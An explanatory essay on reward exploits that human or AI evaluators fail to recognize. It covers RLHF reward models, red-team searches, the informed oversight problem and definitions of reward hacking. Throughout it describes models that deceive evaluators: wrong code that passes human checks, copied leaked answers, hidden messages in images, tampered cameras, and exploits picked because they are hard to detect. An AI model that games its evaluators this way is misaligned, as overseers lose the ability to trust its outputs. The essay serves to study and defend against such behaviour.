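# Reward exploits that evaluators cannot recognize as exploits

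## How reward models are trained and searched for exploits

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another AI system in place of a human judge. Developers build it from human judgements, train a language model to earn high scores from it, and then look for reward exploits, which are bad outputs that score highly. Many exploits are obvious to a human reader, but others look like good work to the person checking, so a search that relies on that person's judgement will miss them.

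*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of a wrong program that a human evaluator accepted. A language model trained on a reward that imitated human checking wrote a Python program for a problem from APPS, a collection of difficult algorithmic coding problems. The evaluator, an experienced Python programmer, had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct and could run it on test cases of their own. It passed all four tests the evaluator wrote, and the evaluator concluded with full confidence that it was correct. APPS has its own tests for each problem, 34 on average, and the program passed only 26.8% of those for this one. A program written by the same model before this training passed none of the APPS tests, but its error was easier to catch because it failed the evaluator's first test. Wen and colleagues chose this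 case from a larger human study as an illustration, so it shows that such outputs occur but not how often.

### From human comparisons to a score

The training method behind this example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to increase a reward that stands in for human approval. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three basic steps. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on questions paired with good answers, so that it responds to instructions instead of just continuing the text. Next, they collect comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and fit a reward model to those picks. Finally, they train the language model, called the policy at this stage, to give answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers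 also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the score comes from checking the answer directly, as with a math problem.

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns every item a hidden strength $p > 0$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If one writes each strength as $p = e^{r}$, the probability becomes $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The quantity $r$ is the reward. In practice the reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, $r_\theta(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. For a pair in which the evaluator chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, the training loss is

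$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss for each comparison is calculated by subtracting the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score, converting the difference into the probability that the evaluator would choose as they did, and taking the negative logarithm of that probability. When both answers have the same score, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores two points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters $\theta$ to minimize the average loss over all comparisons.

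The loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so a reward is high or low only relative to the rewards of other answers. Adding ten points to every score would not change the loss. The loss also has no term for whether the chosen answer was correct. If evaluators tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, scoring the confident answer higher lowers the loss. A reward model that fitted its data perfectly would therefore reproduce the evaluators' mistakes as well as their good judgement.

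### Training the policy against the score

Once the reward model exists, developers train the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The left-hand term is the average reward of the answers that the policy $\pi$ produces. The right-hand term penalizes drift from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here, the divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$ over the policy's own answers. The penalty is large when the policy often gives answers that the starting model would almost never have given. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is needed to offset a given amount of drift.

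Lambert notes that most RLHF implementations in 2026 still use this penalty. Without a restraint like it, a policy can start to produce repeated text, sudden changes of language, or mathematical reasoning that reads well but ends in a badly wrong answer.

The penalty restrains drift, and its bearing on correctness is indirect. The policy that maximizes the objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r_\theta(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

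where $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. With $\beta = 0.5$, an answer that scores two points above another gains on it by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55. True quality appears nowhere in the formula. A right answer and a wrong one that begin equally likely and earn equal reward will end equally likely. It follows that the penalty works best against strange outputs, which the starting model would rarely produce. A fluent wrong answer that was already fairly probable costs the policy little.

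Developers can also use a reward model without changing the policy. In best-of-$n$ sampling, they draw $n$ answers to a prompt and keep the highest-scoring one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this method alongside reinforcement learning in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labelers. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and tracked the gold score while optimizing against the smaller models. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. A KL penalty affected the gold score much as stopping training early did, though they cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

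That experiment defined the gold model's output as correct, so it could detect where a smaller reward model differed from the gold model but not where the gold model itself was wrong.

### Three rewards and the gaps between them

Because a judge can be wrong, Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The true reward is the actual quality of the output, such as whether a program is correct. The human reward is the verdict of the available human evaluator, typically one person with limited time. The training reward is the score developers use in training, usually the output of a reward model.

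The APPS experiment had all three rewards. Wen and colleagues used the full set of tests as the true reward, counting a program as correct if it passed every one. This is an approximation, because a program could pass all the tests and still fail on an input they don't cover. The human reward was the evaluator's verdict after ten minutes. Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they built a substitute for the training reward. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly relied on their own tests, averaging 2.4 per program, with simple input values. The substitute therefore gave the policy a reward of 1 if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, and 0 otherwise.

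Two kinds of error can separate the three rewards. Reward-model error is a disagreement between the training reward and the evaluator's verdict, as when a reward model gives a high score to gibberish that any reader would reject. Evaluator error is a disagreement between the evaluator's verdict and the true reward. If the program that passed the evaluator's four tests also passed the two tests used in training, as the training encouraged, then the training reward and the evaluator agreed, and all of the error was evaluator error.

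The two errors need different fixes. Developers can reduce reward-model error with more data from the same source. They show the output to an evaluator, record the verdict and retrain the reward model with the new label. This does not reduce evaluator error, because an evaluator who misjudges an output supplies another wrong label, and the retrained reward model follows that label more closely than before.

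Wen and colleagues argue that exploits that deceive people are more harmful than those that don't, because people who recognize a bad output can reject it before it does damage. Wen and colleagues also point out that exploits that deceive people should be harder for training to produce. The policy receives the training reward and never the human reward, so an exploit of the training reward must also work on the human reward. This is plausible because developers derive the training reward from human judgements, including their weaknesses.

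### A search for exploits in four steps

A red team is a group of people or models that deliberately searches for a system's failures. When the target is a reward model, the search has four steps:

1. The red team generates a large number of outputs, often with a policy that it has trained or steered toward high reward.
2. It keeps the outputs that the reward model scores highly.
3. An evaluator judges whether each of these outputs is good or bad. The evaluator may be a person, a group, an AI judge, or a person with tools.
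4. The red team counts the outputs that the evaluator judged bad and reports them as exploits.

REFORM, a method presented in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), searches for bad answers that the reward model scores high and good answers that it scores low. To find the bad answers, it starts with a policy that favours what people reject, such as one trained on human comparisons with the labels reversed. At each step, the method takes the policy's most probable next words and picks the one that maximises the reward plus a term that keeps the text fluent. A bad answer passes the reward filter if it scores higher than the good answer from the original human comparison. Two AI models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4, served as evaluators and checked whether each answer was still good or bad as intended. The success rate covered only the answers that passed this check.

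Pathmanathan and Huang require a failure to be "unambiguously preferred or non-preferred". This is reasonable for their purpose, because they added the failures they found to the reward model's training data and had to know which answer in each pair was the bad one. But under the same rule, a bad answer that both AI judges mistook for a good one would count as a failed attempt to write a bad answer. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) likewise counted a high-scoring answer as a success for their search only when a separate judge (a larger reward model, an AI judge or a person) rated it the worse of two. They acknowledged that their AI judges might be fooled as well, which would make the count too low.

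High-reward outputs fall into four groups according to their true quality and the evaluator's verdict.

| True quality | Evaluator's verdict | What the output is | Error involved | In the red team's count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good output that deserves its reward | None | No |
| Good | Bad | Good output wrongly rejected | Evaluator error, which looks like reward-model error | Yes |
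| Bad | Bad | Recognized exploit | Reward-model error | Yes |
| Bad | Good | Unrecognized exploit | Evaluator error | No |

If the evaluator judges a bad output good, the search drops it at the third step, and the search records don't distinguish it from a good output that deserved its high reward. Doubling the number of outputs the red team examines would not reveal these exploits, because the search would drop any new ones at the same step. The count of exploits can also be too high, since it includes good outputs that the evaluator wrongly rejected. If developers then retrain on those outputs, they teach the reward model to give good work lower scores.

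Suppose a red team collects 100 high-reward outputs and the evaluator correctly rejects ten of them. We can't tell from that count whether those ten were the only bad outputs or whether there were sixty and the evaluator missed fifty. If developers retrain the reward model on the ten rejected outputs, similar outputs will lose their high scores. A second search with the same evaluator may well find fewer exploits, even if fifty that it missed still earn high reward.

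A red team may find nothing because the reward model has no exploits or because all of its exploits get past the evaluator. If nobody has measured how many bad outputs the evaluator would catch, it is unclear how much a low count supports a claim that the policy is safe to use.

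## Why some flaws are hard for an evaluator to find

An experienced programmer did not find the flaw in the wrong APPS program in ten minutes, but the problem's test suite exposed it. Whether a flaw is detectable depends on who is checking, how much time and money they can spend, and what tools they have, so a claim that a flaw is "undetectable" is incomplete without those details.

### How perception limits a verdict

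Mahran (2026) formalizes this in *What Lies Beyond Perception*. Let $P(s)$ be what an evaluator perceives of an output $s$, and let $g$ be the rule that turns perceptions into verdicts, so that the verdict on $s$ is $g(P(s))$. If two outputs look the same to the evaluator, then $P(s_1) = P(s_2)$, so $g(P(s_1)) = g(P(s_2))$ for every $g$. For example, suppose a reviewer judges programs only by running two test inputs. If a correct program and a wrong one return the same answers on both, the reviewer must accept both programs or reject both, so one of them will get the wrong verdict however carefully the reviewer thinks about the results.

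Adding a third test input or a better debugging tool changes $P$, which in this model creates a new evaluator. Showing the two programs side by side can also help, because the pair is a new input and a reviewer who finds no fault in either program alone may notice that they differ.

Mahran derives two further results. First, an evaluator who can't tell two outputs apart also can't report that blind spot from looking at them separately, because the report depends on the same perceptions as the verdict. Second, adding an evaluator helps a group distinguish more outputs only if the new evaluator can tell apart a pair that nobody else in the group can, so a second reviewer who runs the same two inputs as the first doesn't help.

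The model assumes that an evaluator always reacts to the same input in the same way. People are less consistent, and many real misses involve flaws that the evaluator could have noticed. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Looks Fine to Me*, a study of 36 people with at least basic Python skills. Each participant completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the supplied checks didn't reveal. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

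One task was to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the total should then be zero. Rerunning the example from the task description might not have exposed it. Across all tasks with a usable result, participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases. They did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71, but their tests produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35, and they misread that evidence in five of those. Participants rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained.

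After three tasks, participants saw their results, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They had the same tools in both rounds and were about equally likely to do extra checking, but they recognized more of the defects in the second. Some of the improvement may have come from practice.

### Time, expertise, resources and missing information

An evaluator with the skills and tools to find a flaw can still miss it by running out of time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes this problem for people who oversee AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents act and produce outputs faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. However, participants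 chose their own pace, and part of the extra time came from repairing the defects they found.

More time helps little if the evaluator lacks the expertise to recognize the flaw. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives the example of a non-technical chief executive supervising a coding agent that proposes to restructure the company's login code. The agent then inspects the code and discovers a hidden timing bug that the change would expose, causing occasional login failures when many people use the system at once. The chief executive can't inspect the code herself, so she would learn of the problem only from failure rates and complaints. In the Python study, beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though the groups were small, with six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

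*Governing AI Agents* (2025) likewise treats cost and lack of skill as separate obstacles to complete monitoring. It cites the economist Kenneth Arrow, who observed that people hire agents for their specialized knowledge and so can't fully check their work. Developers face the same difficulty when they train a policy to do work their evaluators could not do themselves.

In other cases a method exists that would find the flaw, but it would take more time or computing power than anyone has. Testing a program on every possible input is a simple example. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has $2^{128}$ possible inputs, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, and an error might affect only one of them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone training certain kinds of classifier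 can plant a flaw that no efficient algorithm can detect, even with full access to the model and its training data.

Finally, the output may not contain the information that would reveal the flaw. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that chooses actions by predicting what cameras and other sensors will show. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. If the resulting footage is identical to genuine footage, no expert could tell them apart, even with unlimited time. A sensor that the system had not tampered with might still reveal the difference.

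Different evaluators can miss the same flaw for different reasons. A programmer may miss the refund error for lack of time, while a manager who can't program may miss it for lack of expertise.

### The informed oversight problem

Choosing an evaluator more capable than the policy doesn't always avoid these difficulties. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), an article from the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains why. A weaker agent A produces an output $y$, and a stronger agent B gives it the reward $B(y)$. B wants A to do its best according to a standard $U(y)$, which serves as the true reward. The arrangement works if A can't predict where B's rewards depart from $U$. If A can predict this, it can get more reward by exploiting B's errors than by doing good work. This difficulty, called the informed oversight problem, can arise even though B is more capable, because while producing $y$,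 A may have done reasoning that B did not.

**A partial Sudoku.** In a Sudoku puzzle, the solver fills a grid with numbers so that none repeats in any row, column or box. Suppose A has to fill in only some of the empty cells, and $U$ is high if those entries belong to a complete solution. The grid must have many solutions and be much larger than the ordinary 9-by-9, which a computer can solve in moments. A solves the whole puzzle and submits part of its answer. B can also find complete solutions, but most of them conflict with A's entries. This doesn't show that A's entries are wrong, because A may have found a different solution. To check them, B would have to complete the grid from those entries or show that this is impossible, and it may not be able to do so even if it is good at solving the original puzzle.

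A can remove the difficulty by submitting its complete solution. B then only has to check that the entries match and that no number repeats where it shouldn't. A has a reason to cooperate, since proving its answer is good will raise its reward.

A **one-way function** $O$ is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. One example is SHA-256, which turns an input of almost any length into a string of 256 bits. In jessicat's example, a string $y$ is good if it equals $O(111x)$ for some $x$, meaning that A produced it from an input beginning with 111. If $x$ is 128 bits long, B might have to try up to $2^{128}$ candidates to find it, which would take about $10^{19}$ years at a trillion guesses per second. But if A reveals $x$, B can compute $O(111x)$ once and compare it with $y$. As with the Sudoku, A can give a short proof that the output is good, and benefits from doing so.

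B now wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. A could hide a message in tiny changes to a picture's colors, and B couldn't tell that picture from a clean one. B must therefore give both the same score, which either rewards A for hiding messages or gives A no reward for making clean pictures.

This case is harder because an honest A has no short way to prove that its output is good. The one-way function has the same problem if we reverse the standard, so that $y$ is good if it does *not* equal $O(111x)$ for any short $x$. A is supposed to generate $y$ at random, which would almost certainly give a good string. If A cheats by computing $y$ from a short $x$, revealing $x$ would prove that $y$ is bad. But if A is honest, it has no comparable proof to offer, because B would have to rule out every short $x$. Likewise, the method for extracting a message from the picture would prove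 that the picture is bad, but no similarly short demonstration would prove that it is clean.

A comment on Arbital's *Informed oversight* contrasts solving a Sudoku with producing an output that might contain a hidden message. A policy can justify a good Sudoku answer, and it is easy to give it an incentive to do so. With the hidden message, there is a short proof only when the output is bad, and the policy would lose reward by supplying it. The commenter expects realistic cases to involve many arguments on both sides, which leaves the question of how to elicit the negative ones. Computer programs often resemble the hidden-message case, because one input that produces a wrong answer proves a program wrong, while proving it correct usually takes much more work. Even if a policy could identify an input that breaks its own program, a reward for approval would give it no reason to mention that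 input.

Asking the policy for an explanation doesn't by itself remove the conflict. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* considers a suggestion to reward the policy for both its output and an informative explanation of it. Suppose a picture with a hidden message earns 10 points if the evaluator doesn't know about the message and 0 if it does, and a good explanation earns 3 points. The policy then gets 10 points for staying silent and only 3 for explaining.

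Saunders proposes that the evaluator score the output before reading its explanation, and give points for an explanation only if it contains something new. Revealing the message would then earn 13 points the first time. Afterwards, the evaluator would know the trick and give low scores to outputs that used it. Saunders acknowledges that a policy might be able to use a trick before it can explain the trick well, and that the proposal fails for deceptive actions whose explanations don't help the evaluator recognize similar ones.

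Another approach is to let the evaluator inspect the policy's reasoning. jessicat points out that this requires the evaluator to understand something about how the policy works internally. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts informed oversight as a principle and would give the overseer access to everything the system knows, including information the system can't explain. It also notes that this approach is limited because an output can cause harm through a side effect the system itself didn't know about. The same limit applies when a policy writes a wrong program without representing the error anywhere, because the evaluator would have no hidden knowledge to find. Critiques and debate are other ways to bring out arguments against an output.

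### Rare detection and no detection

An evaluator who finds a flaw only occasionally can still influence what a policy learns. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders describes an agent that must write an original analysis using a library too large for the evaluator to read. The evaluator checks the analysis for copying against a random sample of the books. Any copied analysis then has some chance of being caught, and the evaluator can make up for a small chance with a large penalty. Saunders quotes Jeremy Bentham's 1789 argument that the less certain a punishment is, the more severe it must be.

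To see how large the penalty must be, set the reward of the best honest output at 0. An exploit earns 1 if the evaluator misses it and loses $L$ if the evaluator catches it. If the evaluator catches it with probability $p$, its average reward is

$$(1-p)\cdot 1 - p\,L.$$

The exploit's average reward, $(1-p) - pL$, is negative when the penalty $L$ exceeds $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the chance of detection. With a 1% chance of detection, the average is $0.99 - 0.01L$, so the penalty must exceed 99 to make it negative. With a 0.1% chance, the penalty must exceed 999. With a 0% chance, no penalty can make the average negative, because it is 1 whatever the value of $L$.

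When evaluators miss flaws because they lack time or expertise, random audits can often help. A team that can't review everything could examine a random 1% of outputs thoroughly, or hire a specialist to review that sample. If the review always found the flaw, each exploit would have a 1% chance of being detected. Audits don't help when a camera has been tampered with and the evaluator has only its footage to go on, because the chance of detection stays at zero however much footage they examine.

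The example where a good string must not come from a short input lies between these extremes. The evaluator could guess one 128-bit $x$ at random and check whether $O(111x)$ equals the submitted string. If A had cheated with an input of that length, the guess would catch it with probability $2^{-128}$. A penalty of about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ would in theory be enough to deter cheating, but training would almost certainly never apply it.

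The scheme works only if every exploit has some chance of being detected and the policy correctly accounts for the rare penalty. A policy that learns only from experience might not. With a 1% detection rate, there is a 37% chance that 100 exploits in a row go unpunished ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$), and training would reinforce the exploit during such a run. Rewards also vary so much that their average is hard to estimate. With a penalty of 150, an exploit loses 0.51 points on average, but its reward has a standard deviation of about 15. It would take nearly 900 exploits for the standard error of the estimated average to fall to the size of that loss.

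The calculation also assumes that the evaluator never punishes honest outputs by mistake. If the evaluator wrongly gives the same penalty to a fraction $f$ of honest outputs, their average reward falls to $-fL$. For the exploit to earn less than that, the penalty must satisfy

$$L > \frac{1-p}{p-f}, \qquad \text{provided that } p > f.$$

If the evaluator punishes 1% of exploits ($p = 1\%$) and 0.5% of honest outputs ($f = 0.5\%$), the required penalty is 198, double the 99 required when it punishes no honest outputs. If it punishes 1% of both, the exploit stays 0.99 points ahead on average, however large the penalty. A small detection rate therefore helps only if the evaluator is more likely to punish an exploit than an honest output.

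Even when the evaluator makes no such mistakes, a policy that is unsure whether it might break a rule by accident may become too cautious. In Saunders's example, the agent analyzes an obscure blog post instead of writing a more valuable essay on Shakespeare, because the Shakespeare essay is more likely to resemble a book it hasn't read. The policy also has an incentive to choose exploits that are harder to detect. With the penalty fixed at 150, an exploit with a 1% chance of detection loses 0.51 points on average, but one with a 0.5% chance gains about 0.25 points. Saunders suggests setting the penalty from a lower bound on the probability of detection. To do that, developers would need to know how often their evaluator catches the best-hidden exploits.

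## What "exploit" means when no available evaluator can detect one

To measure how often an evaluator catches hidden exploits, developers need a standard for bad outputs that doesn't depend on the evaluator's own verdicts. Several standards are possible, and the choice changes which outputs count as exploits.

### A formal definition and the true reward it needs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average total rewards that a policy $\pi$ earns under two reward functions. The two functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

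$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises one reward and lowers the other. If no switch between two policies in the set does this, the two functions are unhackable.

Their example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth one point to the owner. If the robot earns a point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, it earns more by cleaning only the attic, which is worth one point to the owner, than by cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which are worth two. The rewards are therefore hackable. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the rewards are unhackable. The robot still earns nothing for the kitchen, but it can't increase its own reward by switching to a set of rooms that is worth less to the owner.

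The definition is symmetric, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that the owner cares only about the attic and the robot earns a point for every room. This is the same hackable pair with the true reward and the proxy swapped, but now cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen is the mistake. The formula can show that two rewards rank two policies in opposite orders, but someone has to decide which reward is wrong before applying it.

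Disagreement of this kind is also very common. Skalse and colleagues consider any set of policies that contains an open set, which means roughly that it includes some policy and every slight variation of it. They prove that two rewards are unhackable on such a set only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. For a finite set of policies, by contrast, they prove that every reward has another that ranks the policies differently and is still unhackable with it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second theorem by excluding the special case in which the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each situation) all lie on a single line.

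Almost any imperfect training reward is hackable, so a developer learns little from finding out that a particular one is. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward may never lead to hacking. An agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change, even if its reward would wrongly rank doing so below clean plates.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a narrower definition. They require the training reward to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, such as a language model before RLHF. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a reasonable training reward because higher speeds go with shorter commutes when people drive normally. The requirement rules out a training reward that is simply the opposite of the true one, since a policy that maximized it would not be exploiting a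 good proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the rest of the definition as a single inequality. The training reward is hackable if

$$J_R(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) < J_R(\pi_{\text{base}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{proxy}}$ is the policy that maximizes the training reward and $R$ is the true reward. In words, full optimization leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start.

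Like the first definition, this one needs a true reward, since $R$ appears on both sides. It also describes a whole policy, whereas a red team examines single outputs. Suppose the base policy writes 30 correct programs out of 100. The optimized policy writes 40 correct ones, and 35 of its wrong programs get past the evaluator. Average true reward has gone up, so this is not reward hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, even though 35 of the programs are unrecognized exploits.

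### Six candidates for the true reward

Let $U(x,y)$ be the true reward of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, with 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one.

The simplest choice is $U(x,y) = H(x,y)$, where $H$ is the available evaluator's verdict after their usual check. This is reasonable for matters of that person's own taste. If someone asks for a name for their boat and likes the suggestion, there is no further fact they could have missed. Developers can also observe $H$ directly, unlike most of the alternatives. But under this definition, the wrong APPS program that the evaluator accepted counts as good. The definition also makes unrecognized exploits impossible, because such an exploit would have to be a bad output that the evaluator judged good, and here any output the evaluator judges good is good.

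A second candidate is correctness. Here $U(x,y) = 1$ exactly when $y$ meets a specification that doesn't mention anyone's opinion of $y$. This definition works best when the specification is short and complete. For example, a sorting program is correct if it returns the same items in order for every possible list, whatever a reviewer thinks of it.

An answer can be correct for the wrong reason. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained language models on math problems that began with the correct answer, disguised as a problem ID. One problem asks how many ways seven books can be arranged on a shelf, with two Chinese books together, two English books together, and no two of the three math books side by side. A trained model ended its reasoning with the equation $2! \times 2! \times 3! \times 4 = 48$. The correct answer is 48, but that product is 96. If correctness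 covers only the final number, this is a good output. Wang and colleagues hold that the true reward must also require a complete and sound process. That requirement is sensible, but the evaluator then has to check every step as well as the result.

One could instead judge an output by its **later consequences**, setting $U(x,y)$ to the value of what happens once someone acts on $y$. This works well in the traffic example, because planners want short commutes and can add up everyone's travel time afterward. The standard fails when the outcome depends on luck. An adviser who tells a client to spend their savings on lottery tickets has given bad advice even if a ticket wins. Averaging over the possible outcomes would fix this case, but someone has to supply the probabilities. Someone also has to decide how good each outcome is, and some outcomes take decades to arrive.

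A fourth possibility is to keep the same evaluator but improve their circumstances. Let $H^{+}(x,y)$ be the verdict that person would reach with a stated amount of extra time, information and help, and set $U = H^{+}$. For example, most of the programmers who accepted code that ignored customers' refunds would presumably have rejected it after seeing it fail the right test. We can say they missed something without a formal specification, so the same reasoning extends to essays and business plans, which have none.

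The weakness of this standard is that it leaves "help" unspecified. An AI assistant that argues skilfully for a wrong answer might leave the evaluator more convinced of it than before. The amount of help matters too. $H^{+}$ is just the available verdict when there is no help, but it should match the correct answer, where one exists, when the evaluator has every relevant fact and unlimited computing power. An exact statement of the standard therefore has to list the resources, for example "this programmer, with eight hours, the full test suite and a second reviewer".

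The next candidate sets $U(x,y) = 1$ when the model that produced $y$ itself represents $y$ as true, or as meeting the requirements of the task. The idea comes from work by Christiano and colleagues on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report facts that it has worked out but that no camera shows. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, which posed the problem, describes an AI system guarding a diamond and compares two situations with identical video. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera.

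Someone now asks the system whether the diamond is still there. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes two ways to turn the system's picture of the world into an answer a person can understand. Direct translation converts the system's picture of what happened, so its answers differ between the two situations. A "human simulator" converts only the observations and fills in the rest as a person would. It answers yes both times, since a person who saw that video would think the diamond was safe. The latent-knowledge standard uses the direct translator's answer, but a policy trained only on human verdicts could earn full reward by giving the human simulator's answer.

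In a talk on his work with colleagues, Christiano described the most favourable cases for this approach, where it is clear what a model knows and how to express it in human terms. For instance, a video model might infer the positions and speeds of objects to predict the next frame. He argued that success in such cases alone would provide much of what is needed for safe deployment.

Two problems remain. First, the model can be wrong. If it represents a harmful dose of a drug as safe, its advice to take that dose counts as good. Second, nobody yet knows how to build a direct translator. The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals for eliciting latent knowledge and awarded 32 prizes, but its write-up includes counterexamples to prizewinning strategies.

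Finally, an exploit can be defined by its cause, as an output that earned its reward through something other than the intended quality. Wang and colleagues called a response a hacking sample if it earned the training reward only while a loophole existed. Where the prompt leaked the answer, they replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed. In another setting, the automatic checker accepted any negative number as well as the right answer, and one model put a minus sign in front of its result. There, they rescored the responses with a checker without that flaw.

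Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests a related strategy for the diamond. The strategy is to learn from examples without tampering why the predicted video normally shows the diamond in place, and then test whether that reason still applies to a new case.

A causal standard can separate two models that both answer 48, one by counting the arrangements and the other by copying the leaked answer. It can't be written as a function of $x$ and $y$ alone, because it depends on how the model arrived at $y$. For the same reason, it can classify a good answer as an exploit. Suppose a reward model gives high scores to long answers, and one long answer is also accurate and useful. Its length caused its score, so it counts as an exploit, although nobody who relies on it will be worse off. The standard also leaves "the intended quality" undefined, and the obvious ways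 to define it are the other candidate standards.

### Three outputs that separate the candidates

Suppose an evaluator has approved each of the following outputs, and the reward model has scored all of them highly.

The first is a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. It relies on the claim that multiplying the first $n$ primes together and adding one always gives a new prime. The evaluator checked the first five cases, which give 3, 7, 31, 211 and 2311, all of them prime. The sixth gives $30{,}031 = 59 \times 509$, so the proof is invalid, although the theorem is true.

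The second is a program that is supposed to say whether any given year is a leap year. It answers yes for every year divisible by four, so it is wrong about 2100. The evaluator tested it on 2024 and 2025. A company uses the program only for dates before 2060 and then retires it, so the flaw never has an effect.

The last output is advice to a 70-year-old patient who is considering an operation. The operation would probably add two years to the patient's life, but recovery would take six difficult months. People who knew all the facts would still disagree about whether to have it. The output recommends the operation and praises the patient's courage. The patient, who is the evaluator here, approves of the advice.

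| Standard for the true reward | Proof with a false step | Leap-year program | Advice on the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available evaluator's verdict | Not an exploit | Not an exploit | Not an exploit |
| Correctness | Exploit, if the task was to give a valid proof | Exploit | Applies only to the factual claims |
| Later consequences | Depends on whether anyone reuses the false step | Not an exploit | Depends on how one values the outcome |
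| Better-informed verdict | Exploit | Depends on whether the evaluator considers the 2060 cutoff | Depends on the patient |
| Model's own representation | Exploit if the model represented the step as false | Exploit if the model represented the error about 2100 | Applies only to the factual claims |
| Cause of the score | Exploit if checking a sixth case would remove the approval | Exploit if testing the year 2100 would remove the reward | Exploit if the approval depended on the praise |

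The proof shows why a task needs an exact description. The output gave the right answer if the user only wanted to know whether the theorem is true, but it failed if the user wanted a proof. The consequences depend on how readers use the proof after the evaluator has read it. A reader who remembers only the theorem suffers no harm, but one who uses the false step to generate primes will eventually get a number that isn't prime.

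With the program, correctness and consequences conflict directly. Correctness seems too harsh a standard only if one already knows the program's future.

When the evaluator reviewed the program, nobody could be sure that the company would retire it on schedule or that no other team would copy the code. That is a good reason to say the program was wrong at the time and that it was harmless only by luck. An evaluator who knew about the 2060 cutoff might still reasonably accept the program, which would amount to changing the specification from "any given year" to "any year before 2060".

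The advice is the hardest case for standards that need a right answer. One can check the claim about six months of recovery, but there may be no fact about which choice is better for everyone. The patient's verdict has authority because the decision depends on what the patient values. But if the patient would have rejected the same recommendation without the praise, then the praise won the approval that the reasons should have earned. An answer can therefore exploit an evaluator even on a question that has no agreed answer.

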